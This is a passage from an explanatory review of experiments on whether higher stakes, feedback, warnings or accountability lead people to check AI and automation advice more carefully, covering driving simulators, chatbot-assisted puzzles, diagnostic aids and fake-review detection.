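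Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the students simply didn't feel the stakes, since the same kind of bonus had worked for Loft and colleagues. They admit they can't rule this out, and they did not ask students how much they felt was at risk. Two differences between the experiments could also explain the conflict. One is that the extra information was free, so a student who wanted it had no reason to save it for costly missions. When a check costs money, a larger possible loss can make it worth buying.

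The other difference is that the calculator let people test the advice, whereas the extra display showed the Recommender's own working, including its mistakes. If the Recommender had overlooked a storm on the route, for example, the storm was missing from its chart, and a student could find the mistake only by comparing the chart with the map. Opening the display therefore didn't involve consulting other evidence. On missions where every student received the full display, they were more inclined to agree with the advice than when they received the basic one. The experiment is evidence that higher stakes don't make people seek more explanation, but it is weaker evidence that they don't increase checking.

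Larger sums can also make people take over the machine's work. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report for the US Air Force, describes a seven-minute simulation in which 30 people and an automated partner defended a no-fly zone. Each controlled four drones and guarded a separate area. Participants started with $50 and could lose $10 in half of the conditions, or $40 in the other half, if they scored below a set number of points. Shaw chose $40 because earlier research suggested that people start to become averse to losses at about that amount.

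Participants who could lose $40 intervened more often in their partner's area, and fewer enemies got through. But they did not score significantly more points. The scoring system helps to explain this. The more dangerous enemies were worth 50 points if the automation destroyed them in its own area and only 30 if the participant did, while one that reached the no-fly zone cost 30. If the automation misses a share m of these enemies, leaving one to it is worth

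50 × (1 − m) − 30 × m = 50 − 80m

points on average. Intervening is worth 30 points, assuming that the participant hits the target. It therefore pays only if the automation misses more than a quarter of them. The same is true of the less dangerous enemies, for which all the values are half as large.

This break-even point is the same whether the participant could lose $10 or $40. Stepping in more often under the larger threat could prevent some failures but also forfeit points that the automation would have earned. Shaw concludes that people under high risk may rely on automation too little and create needless work for themselves. That is plausible, but fewer enemies got through, which suggests that some of the interventions were useful. These participants were taking over the automation's work, and nobody recorded whether they had looked more carefully before stepping in.

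### Watching the road in bad weather

Ebinger and colleagues measured both checking and taking over in a driving simulator. Their 40 participants used conditional driving automation, which drives the car for stretches while the driver does something else but must be ready to take control. A tablet next to them played YouTube videos, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they looked at the video and at the road. Looking at the road is a good measure of checking because it gives drivers evidence independent of what the system reports.

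Everyone drove the same 33 kilometres of motorway for about 15 minutes at a time. The low-risk drive took place in sunshine. In the high-risk drive, heavy rain reduced visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and Ebinger and colleagues told participants that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

On average, drivers spent 27% of their viewing time on the video in the high-risk drive, compared with 42% in the low-risk drive. They took manual control 3.3 times, compared with 1.3. Their trust in the system, which they rated aloud during the drive on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.8, compared with 5.7. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk.

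That may well be true of risk in the broad sense, but we can't tell how much of the change came from the stakes. Only the threat to drivers' pay clearly raised the stakes. Rain gives a driver reason to think that a mistake is more likely as well as more dangerous, and swerving is evidence that the automation is working poorly. Under the checking rule, drivers who noticed the swerving should have watched the road more even without rain or a threat to their pay.

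In the third drive of the same experiment, the car veered into the next lane for about 20 seconds early in the drive, and then did so again, for half of the drivers. These drivers immediately looked at the road more, although the weather and the pay scheme gave them no new reason to worry, and they went back to their video once the car was behaving normally. These swerves were much stronger than the slight ones in the high-risk drive, so we can't use them to work out exactly how much the slight ones contributed. But the drivers' response makes it a serious possibility that they were cautious in the rain because they expected the car to be less reliable, rather than because the stakes were higher.

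Everyone also did the high-risk drive second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would, if anything, have hidden the effect, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That is a fair answer to the worry that practice made drivers more careful, but it doesn't rule out other changes between the drives, such as boredom with the videos or curiosity about what the simulator would do next. Running the drives in random order, with the same weather throughout and no swerves, would be a far better test of whether higher stakes make drivers check more carefully, even if it gave them less to react to. It would still leave out the physical danger of a real road.

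### Avoiding a better algorithm

Higher stakes can also make people less willing to use a machine at all. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 students to imagine running a business that offered a service. Each student had to assign the work either to an algorithm, which would succeed 70% of the time, or to a human expert, who would succeed 60% of the time. The student then drew a card from a ten-card pack with the same odds to determine whether the service succeeded, and received four euros if it did.

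The odds and the pay were the same for everyone, but the service differed. Some students had to arrange a serious service (driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal case files), and others a trivial one (dating, recipes or weather forecasts). Of the students with a serious service, 51% chose the algorithm, compared with 71% of those with a trivial one. Filiz and colleagues had expected students to think harder about the serious services and therefore choose the algorithm more often.

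Since the algorithm was better, avoiding it led to more failures. The students' choices produced an average success rate of 67.1% for the trivial services and 65.1% for the serious ones. The failures would have harmed mostly the imaginary customers, but by avoiding the algorithm the students also reduced their own chance of winning four euros.

The students did no checking, because they chose between the algorithm and the expert before either had produced anything. A reviewer with the same attitude might reject a machine's outputs more readily when the stakes are high, without examining them any more closely. If the rejected work then went to a human less reliable than the machine, the results could be worse than if nobody had intervened.

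The services also differed in much more than their stakes. Reading a scan is more complex than choosing a recipe, and some students may feel that a person should decide a criminal case no matter how accurate the software is. The students also did not consider all of the "trivial" services trivial, since they rated the recipes 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness.

To remove these differences, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, described a single business decision to 150 students. Half were told that a mistake would barely affect the company's profits, and the rest that it could threaten the company's survival. The success rates were again 70% for a computer program and 60% for a human consultant. Every student earned one euro for a success, so the stakes differed only for the fictional company.

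When the company's survival was at stake, 31% of the students chose the consultant, compared with 17% when little was at stake. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Filiz and colleagues found a larger difference among the 99 business students, of whom 36% chose the consultant when the stakes were high and 12% when they were low. The other 51 students chose the consultant slightly less often when the stakes were high (6 of 28) than when they were low (7 of 23). Those groups are too small to show a real reversal, but the overall difference comes entirely from the business students.

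## Experiments that raised the stakes and measured caught errors

Hösterey found that people checked more at 70 metres than at half a metre, but the aid in that experiment was always right, so the extra checking could not catch any errors. Four other experiments gave people AI advice that was often wrong and varied how much money they could lose by accepting it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Johnson (2026), in a different paper called *Raising the Stakes*, had people diagnose imaginary creatures from X-rays. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, set puzzles and let people consult a chatbot. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small details in films.

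| Experiment | People | How often the AI was wrong | Money at stake for the participant | Feedback on answers | Response to wrong advice when stakes were higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith, first experiment | 85 | Half the time | $0.80 or $0.10 per error, or fixed pay | None | Resisted it no better than people with fixed pay |
| Johnson | 52 | 30% of the time | A bonus of £4.50 or £1.50 | Only in practice | Accepted it more often |
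| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | 450 | About half the time | $0.20 and a lottery entry per question, or nothing | After every question, for the paid group only | Rejected it 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, third experiment | 843 | Almost always | $0.10 gained or lost per answer, or nothing | None described | Asked for it less, and answered correctly 16% of the time, up from 11% |

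### Better discrimination, with pay and feedback together

The clearest improvement came with Shaw and Nave's Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, each of which has an intuitive but wrong answer. In one version, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10.

Participants answered seven puzzles. They could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o on all but one, which was placed at random. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. The 212 people in the control group received neither a bonus nor feedback. The other 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

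When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the control group rejected its answer 20.0% of the time and the group with pay and feedback 42.3% of the time. When it was right, the control group rejected its answer 12.4% of the time and the other group 7.8%. Putting these rates into the formula for discrimination gives

control group: d′ = z(0.200) − z(0.124) = −0.842 − (−1.155), or about 0.3

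pay and feedback: d′ = z(0.423) − z(0.078) = −0.194 − (−1.419), or about 1.2

Participants with pay and feedback were therefore much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected fewer of the chatbot's right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. The exact values are rough, because the calculation treats all the participants in a group as a single reviewer and covers only the puzzles on which they chose to consult the chatbot, but the direction of the difference is clear.

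The improvement probably came from solving the puzzles rather than from studying the chatbot's explanations. On the puzzle without a chatbot, 42.4% of the control group and 64.2% of the other group gave the right answer. People can check the chatbot's answer just by thinking through the sum themselves. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 shillings can see that 10 is wrong.

Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Participants could have learned from the feedback alone that the chatbot makes mistakes and that the obvious answer to this kind of puzzle is usually wrong. People who know that may do better even without the pay.

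An experiment with pay but no feedback suggests that feedback mattered a lot in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Enke and colleagues gave students in Nairobi two puzzles from the same family, including the bat and ball. Students got 34% right with no bonus and 38% right when they could earn $1.30, a difference small enough to be chance. When the bonus was $130, more than the median student's monthly income, they got about 48% right. Raising the bonus a hundredfold added 10 percentage points, while Shaw and Nave's combination of 20 cents, a lottery entry and feedback added 22. The students and the online participants may have differed in other ways, such as how many had seen the puzzles before. But 20 cents and a lottery entry are unlikely to have helped more than a month's income, so the feedback probably accounts for most of the 22-point gain.

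That weakens the experiment as evidence that high stakes lead people to check more carefully. A loan officer who approves a bad loan may not find out for years, and by then probably won't remember why the application looked sound.

Even with pay and feedback, participants accepted 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants with pay and feedback who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 85% of answers right when it was right and 41% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it at most once got 60% right on the puzzles where it would have misled them. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups probably also differed in ability or interest. Participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so they had little sense of when to look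 again.

### More time and fewer caught errors

In Johnson's experiment, people with more at stake worked harder but caught fewer errors. Participants diagnosed a disease from X-rays of creatures called Blockies, which are made of eight blocks. A Blockie has the disease if its X-ray shows at least two symptoms from a list. Participants first practised with the correct diagnoses in view. They then diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI, which was wrong about 12 of them.

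The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would receive a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, and saw a warning on the screen. They could earn £4.50, but the bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Johnson paid everyone £4.50 in the end.)

When participants could see the AI's recommendations, the high-stakes group spent 0.44 standard deviations longer on each diagnosis than the low-stakes group. They were no more accurate overall, and they were wrong more often when the AI was wrong. Johnson had predicted that higher stakes would increase accuracy and reduce over-reliance.

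Participants would have made some of these errors even without the AI. The more telling cases are those where participants had made the right diagnosis alone and the AI then contradicted it. The median participant kept the right diagnosis in 42% of these cases when the stakes were low and 33% when they were high, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). When the participant had been wrong and the AI was right, the median participant switched to the right answer 61% of the time at low stakes and 67% at high stakes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.51). Both differences are consistent with people deferring more to the AI under pressure, but the experiment is too small to establish that they do.

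The extra time does not seem to have helped. In the low-stakes group, each additional standard deviation of time was associated with roughly three times the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, the odds ratio was about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), so slower decisions were no better than quick ones. This is a milder finding than Johnson's description, in which participants deferred more and more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

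Johnson suggests that the creatures were so hard to diagnose that participants couldn't confirm their own judgements, and that under pressure they let the AI share the responsibility. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A slow decision may just mean that the X-ray was difficult or the participant was unsure.

It is also unclear whether the two groups felt different stakes. The median participant in both groups rated the importance of the diagnoses 5 out of 5, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). Because so many people chose the top of the scale, any difference would have been hard to detect. The longer decision times suggest that something about the high-stakes version affected people, but the cause could have been the story, the warning, the larger bonus or the stricter target.

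Haduong and Smith also found that people with money at stake caught no more errors than people with nothing at stake, although their title says that pressure improves decisions. Participants judged a review, saw the AI's verdict and then judged the review again. Some received fixed pay. The others worked through two batches, and each error cost them 80 cents in one batch and 10 cents in the other.

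Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high, partly because they accept good advice more often. When the AI was right and participants had first been wrong, they switched more often on the 80-cent reviews than people with fixed pay did (p = 0.008). Resisting bad advice matters more for catching errors, and high stakes seem to have helped with that only in comparison with low stakes. When participants had first been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer on the 80-cent reviews about as often as people with fixed pay did (p = 0.995), but on the 10-cent reviews they gave in more often than people with fixed pay.

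All of these differences are tiny, with an effect size (rank-biserial correlation) of about 0.02. This means that a randomly chosen result from the better group would be ahead of one from the other group only about two percentage points more often than it would be behind. With 85 people, such a small difference can hardly be statistically significant unless the test treats each judgement as independent. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the low p-values probably overstate the evidence. Participants also took slightly longer on the high-stakes reviews (69.2 seconds on average, compared with 62.6), but times varied so much that this could be chance.

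Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with bonuses, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Several participants admitted to guessing because they found no clues in the reviews. The AI's verdicts didn't help, because Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that it would be wrong about half of them, although it was right about 86% of reviews in general. Participants also had no source to consult or calculation to redo to check those verdicts. If people cannot tell a fake review from a genuine one, raising the stakes won't enable them to catch a wrong verdict.

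Haduong and Smith's second experiment explained the AI's verdict by highlighting the words that had influenced it. Accuracy among the 76 participants was again 49%. People with high stakes were still better at accepting good advice, but by a smaller margin that could easily have been chance (p = 0.553). People with money at stake were worse at resisting wrong advice than people with fixed pay, and this difference was statistically significant on the 10-cent reviews. Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlighting was too persuasive. Some of it made little sense, such as marking the word "is" in one review as a sign that the writer was genuine. In their combined analysis of both experiments, people with fixed pay were slightly better at resisting wrong advice than people who could lose money.

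The participants kept in the study were also unusually attentive. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because people failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to write their answers. An employer with a review process also has to rely on less attentive workers.

### What each bonus rewarded

The amount shown on the screen can be very different from what a correct answer is worth. Participants in Haduong and Smith's high-stakes batch of eight reviews started with a possible bonus of $2 and lost 80 cents per error, so three errors used up the whole bonus. A person who guesses will make at least three errors about 86% of the time, and errors after the third cost nothing.

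We can work out what it was worth to such a person to get one more review right. If they made no errors or one error on the other seven reviews, a correct answer saved the full 80 cents. If they made exactly two, only 40 cents of the bonus was left to save. If they made more, there was nothing to save. The average value is

(8/128 × $0.80) + (21/128 × $0.40), or about $0.12

In the low-stakes batch, the bonus started at $1 and even eight errors would have left 20 cents, so a correct answer was always worth 10 cents. Most participants were more or less guessing, and for someone who was guessing, the stakes differed by about two cents rather than by a factor of eight.

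Participants probably didn't do this calculation. They received no feedback, so they never learned that the bonus was gone, and they may have felt that 80 cents was at stake in every review. But anyone who suspected they had already made several mistakes had good reason to stop trying.

Besides changing the size of the loss, Johnson's bonus also changed how much participants could earn by copying the AI. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 X-rays, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%. If the bonus shrank evenly from 75% accuracy down to nothing at 60%, that participant would have kept about £1 of the £1.50 in the low-stakes group. In the high-stakes group, where the bonus ran out at 75%, they would have received nothing. Participants had seen the AI get 14 out of 20 right in practice, so those in the high-stakes group could have noticed that copying it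 would not earn them a bonus. On this reasoning, they had a stronger reason to overrule the AI, which makes their greater deference more surprising.

However, a target of 90% may have seemed out of reach. People who expected to score below 75% had nothing to gain from another correct diagnosis in the high-stakes group, but did in the low-stakes group. The strict target may also have led people to doubt their own ability, or to assume that the AI must be good if the experimenter expected such high accuracy. An experiment that set the same target for both groups but paid one group more would better test the effect of stakes.

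### Saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an output is right may still avoid an error by declining to decide. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them say they didn't know. In most of the experiments, people with access to AI could choose whether to see its answer. The answers came from Step 3.5 Flash and were almost always wrong, because the researchers had picked details too minor to have been written about much online.

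In the third experiment, participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". Every question came with a reminder of these payoffs. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

| | No AI, nothing at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI available, nothing at stake | AI available, money at stake |
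|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Participants with money at stake asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. Their share of wrong answers was also 11 percentage points lower. About half of that reduction came from more correct answers and the rest from more admissions that they didn't know. This benefit of higher stakes did not require feedback, unlike Shaw and Nave's result.

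It was also small compared with the harm from access to bad advice. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI available answered 92% of the questions and got about 16% right. On average they would have lost 6 cents a question, or 36 cents over the task. Participants without AI would have lost about 3 cents, and anyone who answered "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

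The sums were small, but participants could lose more than the 30 pence they earned as a basic payment for taking part. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes, or a threat to people's reputations, might have a greater effect.

Most participants did not realise that they were probably wrong. In the second experiment, where people rated their confidence out of 100, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 when nothing was at stake. With money at stake, average confidence with AI was 74, although only 17% of those participants' answers were correct. A penalty for wrong answers gives people a reason to hold back when they feel unsure, but the AI's answers had made participants feel much less unsure.

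Access to AI did not significantly weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know" in any of the three experiments that tested this, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted it would. In the third experiment, raising the stakes increased the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. People with AI advice still responded to the stakes, but their baseline share of such answers was close to zero.

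People with money at stake might have done better only because they avoided the advice. To test this, the fourth experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically. Money still raised the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, so some people must have seen a wrong answer and overruled it. Among people without AI, accuracy was 27% with or without money. Money therefore made people more willing to use what they knew about films, or to look for the answer elsewhere, rather than improving their knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking.

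The experiment also cannot show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI gave almost no right answers, so the experiment could not measure how often people rejected correct advice. Someone who dismissed everything the AI produced would have done well, but might do badly with a system that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several more capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly.

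### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because effort could reveal the error in some tasks but not others. People can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle by thinking for another minute. They may remember a film if they try, or find a picture of it online. But reading a hotel review for longer doesn't reveal who wrote it. Johnson's task falls in between, since participants could see the symptoms but had to recognise them in unfamiliar shapes.

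Enke and colleagues found the same pattern without any AI. Very large payments improved answers to the reflection puzzles but not to problems that require a particular method. In one such problem, students had to say how likely it is that a woman with a positive breast cancer test has cancer. They were told that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also comes back positive for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so the answer is about 8%. With the problem in this form, only about one student in nine came close, and the chance of earning more than a month's income did not help.

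In this problem, as in many reviewers' work, people must decide how far to believe an alarm for something rare. Students with more at stake did try harder, spending almost 50% longer on it. But across all the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues suggest that people needed "the right way of looking at the problem", which effort alone doesn't supply. The 68 specialists, both researchers and students, who forecast the results expected the money to have a larger effect. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by a quarter when the bonus went from $1.30 to $130.

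Feedback can correct a mistaken belief about the machine. Haduong and Smith withheld it so that people's trust in the AI would not change during the task, so participants had no way to discover that the AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Five of them wrote that they found AI trustworthy. If people overestimate a machine, higher stakes may even give them a reason to follow it more closely, since they want to be right and believe that it is. But Johnson's participants had seen the AI make mistakes during practice, so this can't fully explain their deference.

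Whether experimenters presented the money as a gain or a loss seems less important. Haduong and Smith presented the bonus as something to lose, because people usually dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain. But Shaw and Nave offered only gains and saw a far bigger change. The amounts don't explain the pattern either, since Johnson offered several pounds and Marcoccia and colleagues offered a few cents.

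What a payment rewards can matter more than its size. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice with a short formula. Suppose that a person gains γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one and makes an effort worth λ to work out the answer alone. A rational person will accept the AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(own answer is right) − λ/(γ + β)

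If a person values the effort of working out their own answer at 2 cents, and a right answer is worth 20 cents more than a wrong one, they will follow the AI even if their own answer would be up to 10 percentage points more likely to be right. If the difference is $2, that margin falls to one percentage point. Higher stakes therefore reduce over-reliance that comes from saving effort, but raising them further helps very little once they are large compared with the effort.

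The formula also assumes that people know how reliable they and the AI are. Someone who believes that a bad system is right 90% of the time will follow it however high the stakes are, unless they think they can do better. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants were probably in this position, since they were confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify distorted pictures with advice from an AI. Every group could earn at most £1.80, but the payment rules gave them different reasons to think for themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if they had worked it out alone. For a third, the extra payment was 6 pence but applied only to pictures the AI was unsure about. This targeted bonus reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved people's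 results. The bonus that applied to every picture encouraged some people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra payment by working alone when the AI would have done better.

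## Experiments that changed something other than the stakes

Some experiments on stakes combined money with feedback or a stricter target, so the effect of the money alone is unclear. Other experiments kept the loss from an error the same and varied another factor that could explain careful checking, such as whether people had seen the machine fail or whether somebody else was also checking. Their results show how much each factor can affect checking on its own.

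### Errors that people can recognise but still accept

People may accept a machine's errors because they can't recognise them, as was probably the case with the fake hotel reviews. An experimenter can test this by giving the same task to people without a machine's advice.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes such a test with 80 students in a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events but stayed silent for 6 out of 100. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six events, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed it 65% of the time, although Skitka had told them that the map and gauges, unlike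 the aid, were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found much the same in a harder task. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Afterwards, 42 of the students worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault, and 14 worked without one. Students with the aid could check its diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

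People with medical training can also abandon a sound judgement. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had scripted its answers to be right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten.

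Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. This safeguard, called cognitive forcing, is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate during the session. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so changing an answer to match it could only do harm. Only 52% of their final answers in that block were right, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first.

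In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken down. We can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the AI's errors, and everyone went through the blocks in the same order. But participants made their initial classifications from the same mismatched material, and these were about as accurate as before. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

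In all three experiments, most people could recognise the errors when they worked alone, so higher stakes had more room to help than with the hotel reviews. But opening more readings would not have been enough for most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. Of those 18 students, 11 had already opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it did not.

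To find out why, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering.

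Manzey and colleagues use the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for looking at information without taking it in. This is a problem for the idea that high stakes make people check more carefully, because a reviewer could respond to higher stakes by opening every file and still not absorb the contents.

### Seeing the machine fail

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment mainly tested the effect of having seen the aid fail. Half of the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the others got only correct ones until the end. When the aid failed at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had, so the catch rates were about 80% and 95%. Only 11 students in total accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

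Students who had seen a failure also checked more. In the groups with the longest sessions, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. One failure sharply reduced their trust in the aid. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high. Like Hösterey's experiments, this suggests that trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do.

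The failure had an effect even though Manzey and colleagues had already told every student that the aid was imperfect and instructed them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, used a similar simulation and had a similar result. People who had not seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. In one of these experiments 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and in another 75% did.

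Students who had not seen the aid fail showed no sign of becoming more careless as its record improved. Of these students, 27% accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 14% after 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, though, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years.

People may check a machine more carefully when its performance varies. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight tasks at once while automation monitored the engine gauges. People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. They noticed nearly all the failures when watching the automation was their only task. The experiment is old and the system was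 simple, but the stakes were the same in every condition, so they don't explain these differences.

Schlicker and colleagues' participants encountered far more errors than Manzey's students, 20 in 40 recordings, but learned little from them. One likely reason is a lack of feedback. In the life-support simulation, a warning light stayed red if a student ordered the wrong repair, so anyone who accepted a bad diagnosis found out. Schlicker and colleagues describe no such signal. A participant who disagreed with the AI had no way to tell which of them was wrong, and the claimed accuracy of 96% was a reason to believe the AI. Participants became less confident in their own initial answers during the session, even though those answers did not become less accurate.

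Beliefs about reliability also explain less than they seem to. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors, as the reliability explanation predicts. But this may be because students who noticed more of the wrong instructions both followed fewer of them and gave higher estimates of how often they occurred. The students also followed most of the wrong instructions even though they underrated the aid, estimating on average that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

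### Warnings and reminders

Besides letting people see a machine fail, experimenters have tried to make them more careful by telling them about the problem. Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training before they used the flight simulation. Some learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others learned that they *must*. A third group learned that they must check, and also that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors result and how to prevent them.

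Students taught that they could check the aid's instructions rejected 36% of the wrong ones, and those taught that they must check rejected 45%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Students taught about over-reliance rejected 57%, significantly more than either other group. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which made no difference.

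*Check the box!* (2023) compares a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility in a more familiar office task. The 93 participants, most of them students, imagined that they worked in human resources and chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, with three planted errors for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated a third because the software had not recognised an academic title.

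One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was therefore essential to check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that data protection law required them to check the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

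The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, participants who had read it opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about the applicants, compared with 8.3 for the group with basic instructions. In the second task, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. But each task had nine measures of checking, and the two groups differed significantly on only one in the first task and three in the second.

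The extra checking did not lead to better choices. The warned group made an average of 4.39 correct choices out of five in each task, while the group with basic instructions averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. This may be because the task was too easy to leave much room for improvement, or because participants sometimes looked in the wrong place. In the second task, all three differences in checking concerned the chatbot transcripts, which covered the applicants' personalities, but people could discover the planted errors only from the applicants' professional profiles.

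The warned participants still rated their own decisions higher than the group given basic instructions did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). A warning can therefore make reviewers more satisfied with their work without improving it.

People who looked at more profile pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49. These correlations don't show that prompting people to check more would improve their decisions, because people who choose to open more pages may also be more able or more interested, and prompting doesn't give others those qualities.

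### Having to answer for a decision

Reminding participants of their responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the number of correct choices. This is surprising because accountability is similar to high stakes, since someone who has to justify a decision could lose their reputation if it turns out badly.

Most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, as Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the main experiment on machines in 2000, holding some students in a simulated cockpit accountable for their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that automation causes. According to *Check the box!*, they also checked the automated aid's recommendations more.

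In one simulator experiment, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports that accountability went with more checking and fewer errors, in one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. This is consistent with the simulator experiment because the result concerns participants who *perceived themselves* as accountable, whichever group they had been in. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise describes an effect among people who perceived themselves as accountable.

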